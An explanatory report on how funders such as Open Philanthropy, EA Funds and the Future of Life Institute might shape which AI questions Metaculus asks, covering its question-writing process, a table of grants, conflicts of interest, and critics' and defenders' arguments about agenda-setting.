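# Sponsor influence on which AI questions forecasting platforms ask

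## How do AI questions get onto a forecasting platform, and where can a sponsor act?

A forecasting platform is a website that collects people's probability estimates about future events, combines them into a single figure and tracks who was right. Metaculus is one of the best known, and AI is among its main subjects. Much of its funding has come from philanthropies that list catastrophic risk from AI among their priorities. They have an obvious interest in what people ask about AI, so it is reasonable to ask whether their money has shaped which questions appear, how they are worded and which milestones they track. A sponsor is anyone who pays for a platform, a tournament, a prize or a set of questions. Sponsors can influence questions only where the procedure for creating them allows it.

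### What Metaculus is and how it earns its money

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded Metaculus in November 2015, according to the *Metaculus* page on the EA Forum. (The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Around the same time, Aguirre was helping to set up the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that now calls for a pause in the development of human-level AI. He told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that the timing was deliberate. He thought that steering the future requires some idea of what is coming, and he meant Metaculus to help both the institute and others making plans. Concern about AI was there from the start, which makes it harder to attribute the platform's AI questions to a later grant.

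Metaculus users enter a probability and, once the outcome is known, receive a score that counts towards rankings and yearly medals. They stake nothing, unlike users of a prediction market, who buy and sell shares in an outcome at a price that serves as the probability. In Metaculus tournaments, the more accurate forecasters also split a prize pool, which is $5,000 for the autumn 2026 Cup.

Metaculus is funded by grants and fees. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, lists one award of $2.75 million in April 2024 on its page *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*. Metaculus began offering forecasting directly to organisations in 2020, and now sells tournaments, private copies of the platform, custom tests of AI systems and the services of "Pro Forecasters", whom it picks for their track records. In September 2022 it became a public benefit corporation,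 a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Three years later it advertised for a head of consulting services, who would ensure that client needs "drive our software capabilities and platform improvements". The advertisement shows that Metaculus wants paying clients to influence what it builds, though it concerned software rather than questions.

### From idea to result

In one fairly ordinary AI question, a user called qumeric (2022) asked when an AI would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The question, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, opened in September 2022.

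Anyone with a Metaculus account can propose a question, and Metaculus staff write many themselves. Many proposals wait for approval. Metaculus explains in its FAQ that it tries to approve only as many questions as forecasters can give proper attention, and that it prioritizes science, technology, effective altruism, AI, health and geopolitics. AI questions therefore get priority under a standing policy, even if no sponsor asks for it.

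Sponsors can also act more directly, by commissioning questions. A client who wants a tournament describes its goals, and Metaculus breaks the client's problem down into "focused questions". For the hedge fund Bridgewater, it writes questions about the fund's own strategic topics. The sponsor's choice of subject is public in these cases. An outside partner can also choose the questions itself. Metaculus credited the blogger Scott Alexander with curating the questions for a 2025 contest named after his blog, Astral Codex Ten. For the 2026 edition, a post on the blog, *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, invited readers to send in ideas and promised the ten best contributors between $150 and $700 each.

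A grant can shape a platform's questions less visibly than a commission. In July 2022 Metaculus was looking for an AI Forecasting Lead to develop "a comprehensive AI forecasting agenda". Funding a post like that would probably lead to more AI questions, even if the funder never suggested one.

Next, someone has to turn the subject into an event that a stranger could check. Forecasters call this operationalisation. It produces the resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as yes, no or a given number. Vague wording makes a question hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat that needed an arbiter near the end of 2021, because its terms left unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant. The problem is worse for AI questions. A guide called *Best practices for question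 writing* gives "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a standard example of a term with too many meanings.

Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test, which the company credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, that asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and tell you definitively if the criteria had been met. One of the failing examples is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because there is no agreed way to tell one AI goal from another. Metaculus advises writing several narrower questions that together get at the theme. The advice is sensible, but it gives question writers considerable discretion. A worry about AI goals could become a question about a laboratory test, a reported incident or a new law, and any of these could pass the test.

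The question by qumeric measures progress in AI by a gold medal at one named contest. An older Metaculus question about the school mathematics olympiad, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), adds a condition. "Open-source" excludes the leading companies' closed systems, so the date being forecast may fall well after an AI first wins gold. A sponsor worried about how fast the most advanced AI is improving would have reason to leave the condition out, while one worried about dangerous models that anyone can download would want it in. Both versions are honest, but a reader who remembers only "AI wins gold" could come away with a different year depending on which version they saw.

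The time horizon is another such choice. Forecasts on qumeric's question could run to the end of 2079, but a client with a decision to make next spring would want a question that resolves sooner.

Question wording can be slanted without a sponsor's influence. Metaculus normally rejects a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it seems important enough to justify the work. That rule probably favours questions about published contest results and benchmark scores over questions about harms that take investigation to establish.

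Volunteers called Community Moderators then review the questions that users propose. (According to the FAQ, Metaculus appoints them, but according to the guidelines, the community elects them.) Authors should write in a neutral tone, and moderators work from Metaculus's published checklist: the headline should claim exactly what the resolution criteria do, two people should look carefully at any controversial subject, and resolution should not depend on somebody using a particular phrase unless it has a formal or well-defined meaning. The last rule would count against a question that depends on a company announcing "AGI".

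Authors can edit a question while it is a draft or awaiting review, and they can invite other users to edit it. Moderators can edit it until forecasting begins, and administrators can edit it at any time. The FAQ and guidelines give clients no special editing rights, but a sponsor's employee could write a question or accept an invitation to edit one, as any other user could. The same documents do not prohibit Metaculus from showing draft questions to a client and acting on the client's comments, nor do they require staff to submit commissioned questions to the volunteer moderators.

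An approved question can be marked "upcoming" for a time while users look for faults. Metaculus set this period at three days when it launched its Cup series in 2025. Once forecasting opens, Metaculus strongly discourages changes, because people have already committed to the old wording. Administrators may still add a clarification if they judge it fair to forecasters. A sponsor who wants a different threshold therefore needs to propose it before forecasting opens.

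On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus lets forecasters choose a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. On a "when" question, they spread probability over a range of dates. Metaculus hides the combined forecast at first so that early guesses do not anchor later ones. It then shows the community prediction, a median of each person's latest forecast, weighted toward more recent forecasts. Forty-one people forecast on qumeric's question, and their median date was 28 November 2025.

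At this stage a sponsor can draw attention to questions by funding prizes. Bridgewater's 2025 contest, with a $25,000 prize pool, drew 3,348 participants and 161,020 predictions on 46 questions, or about 3,500 predictions per question. Bridgewater also used the contest to recruit, so the turnout can't be attributed to the prize money alone. By default Metaculus moves questions with many new predictions or comments towards the top of its home page, so a prize that brings in forecasters can also make a question more prominent, and thus attract more activity, without anyone adjusting the ranking.

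Resolution is the last step. Administrators resolved qumeric's question as 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the community's median forecast. They can also resolve a question as ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Nobody gets a score in either case.

Sponsors have much less room to act when a question is resolved. Under the guidelines, only Metaculus administrators resolve questions, and authors may not reserve the decision for themselves or another community member. The exception is when the resolution criteria name a person or group, called a Resolution Council, to judge the outcome. Metaculus uses councils for questions that it thinks could rank in the top 1% for impact, and a major AI question could easily qualify. The FAQ has no rule barring sponsors, or people they fund, from serving on a council. The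 community guidelines address conflicts of interest only by asking forecasters who argue about a resolution to mention the points they stand to win. This gap in the rules is not evidence that a sponsor has ever used it.

Two of Metaculus's paid services have looser terms. On its page *Work With Us*, Metaculus offers to test a client's AI forecasting systems with question creation, scoring and resolution "all tailored to your specific needs". The client can openly shape the scoring, though the results concern its own bots and not the public crowd. Metaculus also rents out private domains, where only chosen users see the questions, though some questions may also appear on the public site. A client could in principle commission a large batch and publish only the convenient ones. This is speculation, but the FAQ does not make clear who decides which questions become public.

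### What is asked, how it is worded, how it is scored

A sponsor could influence which questions the platform asks, how they are worded, or how Metaculus scores the answers. It helps to distinguish these because each would leave different evidence.

Influence on what is asked covers the choice of subject and the prizes and prominence that direct forecasters to it. The rules openly permit this for commissioned questions, since the choice of subject is a large part of what a tournament client pays for. It is hard to detect from any single question, because each one may be fair, so one has to look for what is missing from the whole set. Influence on wording covers thresholds, conditions and deadlines, and would show up in a comparison between a sponsor's request and the published text, or between two versions of the same milestone. Influence on scoring would mean a resolution that departs from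 the written criteria, or a formula that rewards people for leaning one way. This is the hardest of the three to hide, because forecasters who lost points would have every reason to complain.

Power over which questions a platform asks is a form of agenda-setting, a term from the study of news media for influence over which subjects people think about, as distinct from what they conclude about them. A newspaper can set an agenda without printing anything false, and so can a forecasting platform. If it published a hundred accurate forecasts about AI escaping human control and none about AI in welfare offices, its readers would be well informed about only the first subject.

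Aguirre's experience suggests that this kind of influence matters more than the forecasts do. He told Filan that once a question has a precise definition, it barely ever matters whether the answer is 70% or 80%, and that the valuable part is working out what one needs to know and making it concrete. He made an exception for the arrival of AGI, where he thought a Metaculus date of 2030 rather than 2035 makes "quite a big difference" to what people in AI safety think about. This is one founder's impression, not a measurement, but if he is right, most of the platform's effect comes before anyone forecasts, which is also when sponsors have the most freedom.

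Forecasts have meanwhile become much cheaper to produce. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, and he contrasts them with prediction markets and Metaculus, which have only "a small sample of general-interest questions". People who can ask an AI system their own questions depend less on any platform's list, sponsored or not. But the public forecasts they cite to one another still depend on which questions someone chose to publish.

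## Who has paid for AI forecasting on Metaculus, and for what?

Since 2019, philanthropies have awarded Metaculus at least $12.3 million. About $11.9 million came through Open Philanthropy, in four grants and one contract. The rest came from EA Funds, which collects donations from effective altruists and gives them out through several specialist funds. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

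Two of those funds have backed Metaculus. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) list of grants includes $70,000 for Anthony Aguirre to expand the platform and its community, and its *April 2020* (2020) list includes another $65,000 for him to make Metaculus useful to effective altruist and other organisations. The EA Infrastructure Fund awarded $308,043 in two related grants, as Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues reported in *May-August 2021* (2021). The EA Forum puts the total from EA Funds at "over $300,000" as of August 2022, which seems to leave out Aguirre's two grants. Including them, the total is $443,043.

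| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose | Focus area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $70,000 | Expand the platform and its community | Long-term future |
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | Forecast the future of machine learning | AI risk in the description, Forecasting in the database |
| April 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | $65,000 | Make Metaculus useful to effective altruist and other organisations | Long-term future |
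| 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $234,543 | Staff for about ten tournaments, better tools and a yearly impact survey | Effective altruism infrastructure |
| 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $73,500 | A question author for one year, and prizes | Effective altruism infrastructure |
| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,500,000 | Improve the platform and services | Global catastrophic risks in the description, Forecasting in the database |
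| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | Improve the platform | Global catastrophic risks in the description, Forecasting in the database |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,750,000 | Improve the platform | Forecasting |
| Probably 2024 or later | Open Philanthropy | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with human forecasters | AI risk |

The $12.3 million is a minimum because it excludes anything Metaculus may have received from the FTX Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Future of Life Institute, which have also paid for work on AI risk. The date of the last grant is inferred from its place at the top of a list that otherwise runs from newest to oldest.

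### How much of the money was for AI questions?

Going by the stated purposes, only the $100,000 contract paid specifically for forecasts about AI. The three platform grants total $11.25 million, about 95% of what Open Philanthropy awarded, and none of them was for a particular set of questions.

That contract is the "July 2019 support" in Open Philanthropy's description of the 2022 grant, since Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2019) gives the same month. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy but was not on its full-time staff, recommended it. Open Philanthropy bars such advisers from recommending money for organisations they are affiliated with, and its own decision-makers discuss each recommendation in detail. The contract paid for forecasts, which Prieto (2023) describes as "commissioned" by Open Philanthropy in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI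 Progress Tournament*. They covered 111 questions, which a second platform, Hypermind, ran in parallel.

The $532,400 grant was for testing how well AI systems forecast. Open Philanthropy awarded it after inviting proposals for testing AI agents on "consequential real-world tasks". The description fits the AI Forecasting Benchmark, a tournament series that Metaculus started in the third quarter of 2024 to compare AI systems with top human forecasters. Such a tournament can measure how well a language model predicts elections without including any questions about AI, so the grant should not be counted as evidence that sponsors bought AI questions.

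The direct purchases make up less than 1% of Open Philanthropy's total. This doesn't rule out influence on the questions, because general support pays for the people who choose them, and the funder explained what it hoped to get from those people.

### What Open Philanthropy said it wanted

In 2022, Open Philanthropy expected the $5.5 million to give it, its grantees and "many others" better planning tools in "high-priority areas such as mitigating extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". For the 2023 grant, it said more mildly that it hoped for more accurate forecasts "in domains relevant to Open Philanthropy's work", such as AI and biosecurity, and better decisions by people working in those areas. It repeated this almost word for word in 2024, and added that Metaculus had a strong track record and offered forecasting services directly to organisations.

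These descriptions list subjects but no particular questions. They include no quota for AI, proposed milestone or right to approve what Metaculus publishes. A grant agreement can contain terms that a public summary leaves out, but there is no public evidence of such terms here.

Open Philanthropy expected to use the forecasts itself. In *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) explains that the forecasting team also managed forecasting services for the organisation's own staff, and that grantmakers often made predictions about the grants they approved. Tereick, who led the team, wanted accurate forecasts "on questions that could plausibly influence the choices of these decision-makers", meaning people with high-stakes decisions to make. That is a respectable reason to fund a forecasting platform, but it also implies a preference for certain questions, since a grantmaker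 working on AI risk would find a forecast less useful if it could not change their decisions.

The "Forecasting" label in the grants database makes the connection to AI look weaker than it was. Tereick announced forecasting as an official focus area only in February 2024, so Open Philanthropy must have added that label to the 2019, 2022 and 2023 awards afterwards. Until then, its AI governance team was responsible for forecasting grants. Javier Prieto, one of the new programme's two full-time employees, came from that team. Tereick said the programme would also fund forecasting for global health, but acknowledged that it was part of the organisation's catastrophic-risk side and had historically been closer to that side.

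Metaculus received its largest grant when people who worked on AI policy were responsible for forecasting. They very likely had an interest in what Metaculus asked about AI. The grant record can't show whether they ever acted on that interest by suggesting or discouraging a question.

### Who paid for the question writers?

The smaller of the EA Infrastructure Fund's two grants was much more specific. It provided $20,000 for prizes, leaving $53,500 for an "EA Question Author" to work at Metaculus for a year. According to Daniel and colleagues, this person would probably help determine "which cause areas and topics to run tournaments on", develop questions relevant to effective altruism, summarise others' questions, and keep in touch with effective altruist organisations and local groups.

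This funding has the clearest link to the choice of questions of any in the table. A sponsor with a declared point of view openly paid a small sum for someone to choose topics and write questions from that point of view. The funding was not aimed at AI in particular. The fund's examples of tournament topics were biosecurity, animal welfare, AI, climate change and global poverty. An author who followed that list would have brought Metaculus's questions closer to the interests of effective altruists.

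The larger grant supported staff to run about ten tournaments on such topics with outside partners. Together, the two grants paid for the equivalent of 3.15 full-time jobs, spread over six people.

Michael Aird, who evaluated the grant application, was working with Metaculus on a tournament of his own at the time. He disclosed this and did not vote, but he gathered the information and gave the other fund managers his thoughts. The fund had also received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, Metaculus's main funder, and said it would probably need more. EA Funds therefore made its own decisions but was hardly independent of Open Philanthropy.

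It is less clear who paid for the AI forecasting team. Metaculus was building the team by October 2022, three months after its search for an AI Forecasting Lead, according to a post listed on the EA Forum. That May, it had received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, which had just named extreme risks from AI as a priority. The grant was about ten times the total of all the earlier awards in the table, and a reasonable guess is that it paid for at least part of the team.

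Open Philanthropy's grant may have paid for Metaculus's AI team, but this is a guess. Open Philanthropy described the grant as support for the platform and its services, and did not mention an AI team. Metaculus also had its own reasons to hire one, since its founders had cared about AI from the beginning and the subject was popular with its users. A budget showing which money paid which salaries would show whether the grant funded the team, but not whether Metaculus would have built the team without it.

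### Anthony Aguirre's two roles

Metaculus is tied to the campaign against dangerous AI through Aguirre as well as through money. He told Filan that he is now executive director of the Future of Life Institute "pretty much full-time", and he listed Metaculus among his other roles, along with a physics professorship at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

The institute is both a funder and an advocate. Aguirre said that it funded the first technical AI safety research grants, in 2015, and that it has done more advocacy since its early 2023 open letter calling for a pause. It wants mandatory licences for the most advanced systems and no superintelligence built until developers can give something like provable guarantees of safety. If Metaculus users expect AGI soon, their forecasts support the institute's case for acting quickly.

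This appears to be a conflict of interest, because Aguirre leads a campaign about AGI and also has a role at a company that publishes a well-known forecast of when AGI will arrive. He was open about both roles, which helps, but a reader who sees only the forecast may not know about the campaign.

When Filan asked him how useful Metaculus had been to the institute, he answered, "Surprisingly little, I have found, actually." The forecasts rarely surprised him, and he could think of very few cases in which he had considered something 90% likely and the Metaculus forecast was 10%.

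His answer is reasonably good evidence that the institute has not relied on Metaculus's numbers. He is an interested party, and it is convenient for someone in his position to believe that Metaculus was never much use to the institute. But he was answering a friendly question from Filan, not an accusation, and the flattering answer would have been that Metaculus had guided the institute's work for a decade.

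Aguirre's account is weaker evidence about the questions. He values the work of defining questions above the forecasts, and he said that some of that value had gone to the institute. So the institute benefited from the platform at the stage where a sponsor's priorities could most easily enter. Filan didn't ask whether Aguirre proposes, approves or edits questions about AI, and Aguirre didn't say.

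Metaculus and the institute have run at least one joint project, a workshop called AI Pathways. A May 2023 post on the EA Forum presents forecasts from the workshop on AI risk and policy. This shows that the two collaborated on AI questions in the same year as the pause letter, but not that the institute paid for the questions.

### Other sponsors and partners

Many of Metaculus's partners have little to do with catastrophic risk from AI. Metaculus (2025) reported that more than 17,000 people had registered for its second contest with Bridgewater. Eight of its Pro Forecasters were giving the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regular forecasts on respiratory disease, and the agency had included combined probability estimates in its seasonal outlook for the first time. Metaculus had also worked with GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Bright Line Watch, whose academics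 monitor the health of American democracy. The Bright Line Watch questions came with $2,500 in prizes.

Metaculus calls these organisations partners, which doesn't always mean that they paid. A newspaper or university group can contribute its name and questions while someone else covers the cost. A prize pool is also separate from a fee for running the contest. Bridgewater's $25,000 went to forecasters, and Metaculus does not say what Bridgewater paid for running the contest.

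AI companies have also contributed. In July 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic donated credits for free use of their models to the AI Forecasting Benchmark, according to another EA Forum post. Their interests differ from those of a philanthropy worried about catastrophe, because a good result in a public test helps advertise a model. But the credits supported a contest between forecasting systems, so they are poor evidence that either company has influenced what Metaculus asks about AI.

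These other partners make Metaculus less dependent on one funder's interests, and they bring in questions about influenza, elections and financial markets. They do less to balance the questions on AI, because a hospital-admissions forecast for the CDC doesn't add a question about AI in hiring or policing. If safety-oriented philanthropies are the only sponsors with a strong interest in AI questions, they could dominate that category even while supplying a modest share of the company's income.

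Metaculus's 2025 update lists projects and prizes but doesn't break down income by source, so it doesn't show what share came from Open Philanthropy. As a private company, Metaculus doesn't have to publish accounts as an American charity would. The grants suggest that it relied heavily on Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2024, when it received $11.25 million within two years. It seems likely that Open Philanthropy has provided most of Metaculus's funding, but this is an estimate without figures for consulting and tournament fees.

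### Where the funding stands in late 2026

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Under the new name, its forecasting team invited proposals for using AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. Coefficient Giving planned to award $8 million to $10 million in that round, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million, and was especially interested in decisions about global catastrophic risks. Its separate Forecasting Fund became inactive on 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving says it will continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, of which it names only Navigating Transformative AI.

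Eli Lifland, who has competed on Metaculus and works on AI forecasting, doubted the programme from the start. He commented under Tereick's 2024 announcement that the platforms Open Philanthropy supported, including Metaculus, seemed "underwhelming on publicly observable impact per dollar". He was most enthusiastic about forecasting grants closely related to AI, which would have tied forecasting more closely to AI risk.

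The new arrangement may have a similar effect. Responsibility for forecasting grants passed from an AI governance team to a dedicated programme in 2024, and at least some of it has now gone back to an AI fund. A platform that applies to such a fund has an obvious reason to emphasise its AI questions and to write more of the kind the fund's staff would find useful, even if they don't ask for them.

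## What do critics say about the sponsors, and what is the reply?

For years, critics have attacked the philanthropies that fund Metaculus, mainly over congressional staffing, journalism and a survey of AI researchers rather than forecasting platforms. Only some of their criticisms clearly apply to Metaculus's questions.

### Speculative catastrophe and present harms

The best-known complaint is that Open Philanthropy's money drew policymakers towards hypothetical disasters and away from harm that AI was already doing. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described it at length. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in government and think tanks. A year later, Horizon fellows were working for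 the three senators who worked most closely with majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to researchers at think tanks that advise Washington on AI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the network's focus on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers would neglect biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that Congress has little patience for technology and that "there's a sense that we get one shot". On this argument, the funder could do damage even if catastrophic risk is real, by using up the time that Congress has for AI.

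Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". He said it also funded people in AI policy who did not share its worries about catastrophe. Horizon denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

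A spokesperson for RAND, one of the think tanks, responded to the crowding-out argument by saying that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. That answer works better for a research institute than for the Senate, which may pass only one AI bill. Metaculus is somewhere in between, because it can publish a question about hiring software without deleting one about bioweapons, but its forecasters have limited attention.

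A later dispute, over journalism, is closer to the Metaculus case because it concerns who picks the subjects. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported for Semafor on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms. Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute fund the center. After NBC News revealed that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised the company, OpenAI complained privately that Tarbell had paid the story's author and that the institute, a Tarbell funder, appeared in the story. NBC added a disclosure.

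Tarbell said it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. Nobody in Tani's account showed the reporting was wrong, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in discrediting it. Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, some of them positive about AI, but still thought editors should hesitate before taking in reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view.

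A firewall of this kind stops a funder from ordering a story, but the funder can still increase the number of people looking for stories on its subject, which is presumably why it pays them. The EA Infrastructure Fund's grant for a Metaculus question author had a similar purpose but no firewall, since the fund expected the author to help choose topics. Coefficient Giving is equally open about its Forecasting Fund, which supported tournaments on "questions relevant to our other focus areas". Neither funder could easily deny wanting influence over subjects. However, their statements don't settle whether AI questions about catastrophe displaced other AI questions.

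### The same community produces and cites the numbers

AI Impacts, a research group, invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 responded. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. The figure made headlines, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, both of which have also funded Metaculus.

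Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied effective altruists' campaigns about AI risk, told the magazine that more and more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda" for the AI industry and its regulation. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

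Together, these complaints describe a cycle in which a philanthropy worried about extinction pays a group to ask about extinction, the answer becomes news, and the news makes the next grant look sensible. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make a scholarly version of this argument in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They contend that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. AI forecasting is one of the four practices they examine, so their argument applies to Metaculus more directly than Weiss-Blatt's does.

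Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that somebody should find out, in at least one survey, whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She is right that the question is worth asking, even if someone worried about the risk paid for it. She also said that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people assume. This is less persuasive, because the critics mostly object to the choice of topics. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone still adds to the attention the subject gets by working on it full time.

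Results that don't support a funder's worries are better evidence against the charge of circularity. The Forecasting Research Institute, also funded by Open Philanthropy, ran a months-long tournament on existential risk in 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median for "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions, was 0.38%. The funding clearly didn't buy an alarming answer from the superforecasters, though it did pay for a large group of people to spend months thinking about catastrophe.

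*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* makes the opposite criticism, that Open Philanthropy was too complacent about AI before ChatGPT. It challenges readers to show that anyone who expected advanced AI within 30 years, or put the chance of ruin above 10%, had real power over the organisation's larger grants. Criticism from both sides doesn't make a funder balanced, but the two complaints predict different distortions in the questions, since a complacent funder would have had little reason to commission questions about imminent disaster. Anyone who looks for Open Philanthropy's influence in a set of questions should say beforehand which way they expect it to lean.

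### Forecasts as propaganda

The sharpest warning comes from inside the field, in Nuño Sempere's *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (2026). Sempere argues that forecasts are useful partly because they give everyone the same public number to act on, and that this creates a temptation to use forecasting "essentially as propaganda". He says this would involve asking leading questions, picking forecasters who already sympathise, and asking for probabilities from people with nothing at stake. He doesn't accuse anyone of doing this or give an example.

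Metaculus fits parts of this description. Its users have rankings at stake but no money. It doesn't pick a sympathetic crowd, but one can still form if sympathetic people choose to join. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the forecasting community overlaps strongly with effective altruism and with people concerned about existential risk. They add that this doesn't make any individual forecaster biased. Leading questions would be the easiest part for a sponsor to arrange, and the only way to find them is to read the questions.

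Sempere does not oppose sponsored AI questions. He helped identify the questions for a Metaculus series on the future of AI, according to *Metaculus Launches Future of AI Series, Based on Research*. He would like somebody to put 100 questions about AI on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, with $1 million of liquidity each (money that lets other people trade at a reasonable price). That would cost about eight times as much as all the documented grants to Metaculus. He thinks traders' money would force both dismissive pundits and excitable promoters to correct themselves, although he doubts this is the most efficient way to spend $100 million.

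Betting with real money also distorts forecasts. One reader commented under Sempere's article that nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so a market price will leave out the outcome people most want to know about. If so, betting could work well for forecasting next year's benchmark scores but badly for forecasting extinction. A sponsor could then reassure the public by putting the extinction question on a market and quoting the low price, or alarm the public by putting it to a worried crowd.

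Sempere also suggests that funders promise money in advance, for example $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage. They would release it early if a trusted forecast of such an attack passed a set level, so they could respond before the harm occurred. But the wording of a single question would then be worth $100 million to whoever stood to receive the grants, which is a much stronger motive for interfering with questions than anything in Metaculus's funding record.

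### Money spent out of habit

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch argues that effective altruists have spent close to $100 million on forecasting and can't point to a decision that it demonstrably improved. He contrasts this with the results of other causes, such as hens freed from cages and the about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster for about a year on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money. He thinks the grants continue because forecasting became part of the movement's culture, is fun and feels productive.

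His figures are rough. He wrote that the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for organisations, had received millions, but withdrew the claim when someone from the centre corrected him. He also wrote that Metaculus "continues to receive millions of dollars per year", which matches the grants from 2022 to 2024 but no clearly documented grants since. The total is still believable as an order of magnitude, since one commenter put the Forecasting Fund's grants in 2025 alone at $15.9 million.

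Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that he shared many of the concerns, and he admitted that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had for it. But he said the institute had influenced AI companies' policies on scaling up their systems and had advised senior US national security officials, mostly in ways he could not make public. He thought it fairer to compare the institute with think tanks and providers of public data, whose benefits are also diffuse, than with malaria nets.

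Rosenberg gave one example of forecasters influencing a funder, which outsiders can partly check. Forecasters in the existential risk tournament expected AI systems to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to change the minds of people who disagreed about AI's impact. The funder, Open Philanthropy, later invited proposals for better benchmarks, and Rosenberg says he was told that the tournament had played a part.

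The confidential examples are harder to believe. Rosenberg later explained that the institute had mostly shown its case studies to its funders and let them assess the value. That may be unavoidable with government clients, but a sceptic then has to rely on the judgement of the funders whose spending is in dispute. Another commenter objected that little of the reply would remain if AI were left out. Rosenberg agreed that the institute had spent most of its money on forecasts about AI and on automating forecasting research.

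Abramovitch's objection is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If forecasts change almost nothing, a sponsor gains very little by choosing the questions. Rosenberg's defence supports the critics who worry about agenda-setting, because he says forecasts about AI timelines and risk have had major effects on careers and public debate. Both men could be partly right, since a forecast can draw many people to a subject without improving any decision they make about it.

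Other defenders value forecasting for something other than the final number. In the LessWrong discussion of the same post, someone who runs yearly surveys of AI forecasts said the surveys were meant to show how fast AI was moving relative to people's expectations and to identify accurate forecasters, not to inform important decisions directly. An employee of Founders Pledge, which has made several forecasting grants, had investigated one that set up a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone the employee spoke to saw good forecasts as something like a side effect of writing useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. Aguirre said much the same about Metaculus. If they are right, funders are paying mostly for the choice of questions, so criticism of that choice applies to most of what they pay for.

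### Who pays for questions that nobody will trade on?

Abramovitch also argued that the market was going to fund forecasting platforms by itself. Several people disagreed, and their argument is the best general defence of sponsorship. A betting site earns money from trading volume, and sport and bitcoin supply plenty of it. Rosenberg pointed out that prediction markets give poor incentives to forecast distant or very unlikely events. Abramovitch accepts that markets on useful questions many years away work less well because traders must lock up their money.

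The Swift Centre's representative thought that forecasting had probably received too much funding, but would still spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on maintaining platforms like Metaculus, because many informative markets would never attract enough trading to be reliable. Another commenter had posted questions on Metaculus because he wanted the answers, but so few people made forecasts that he seldom changed his mind. Niko Movich argued more generally that careful thinking about existential challenges needs funding "precisely because it is not self-funding".

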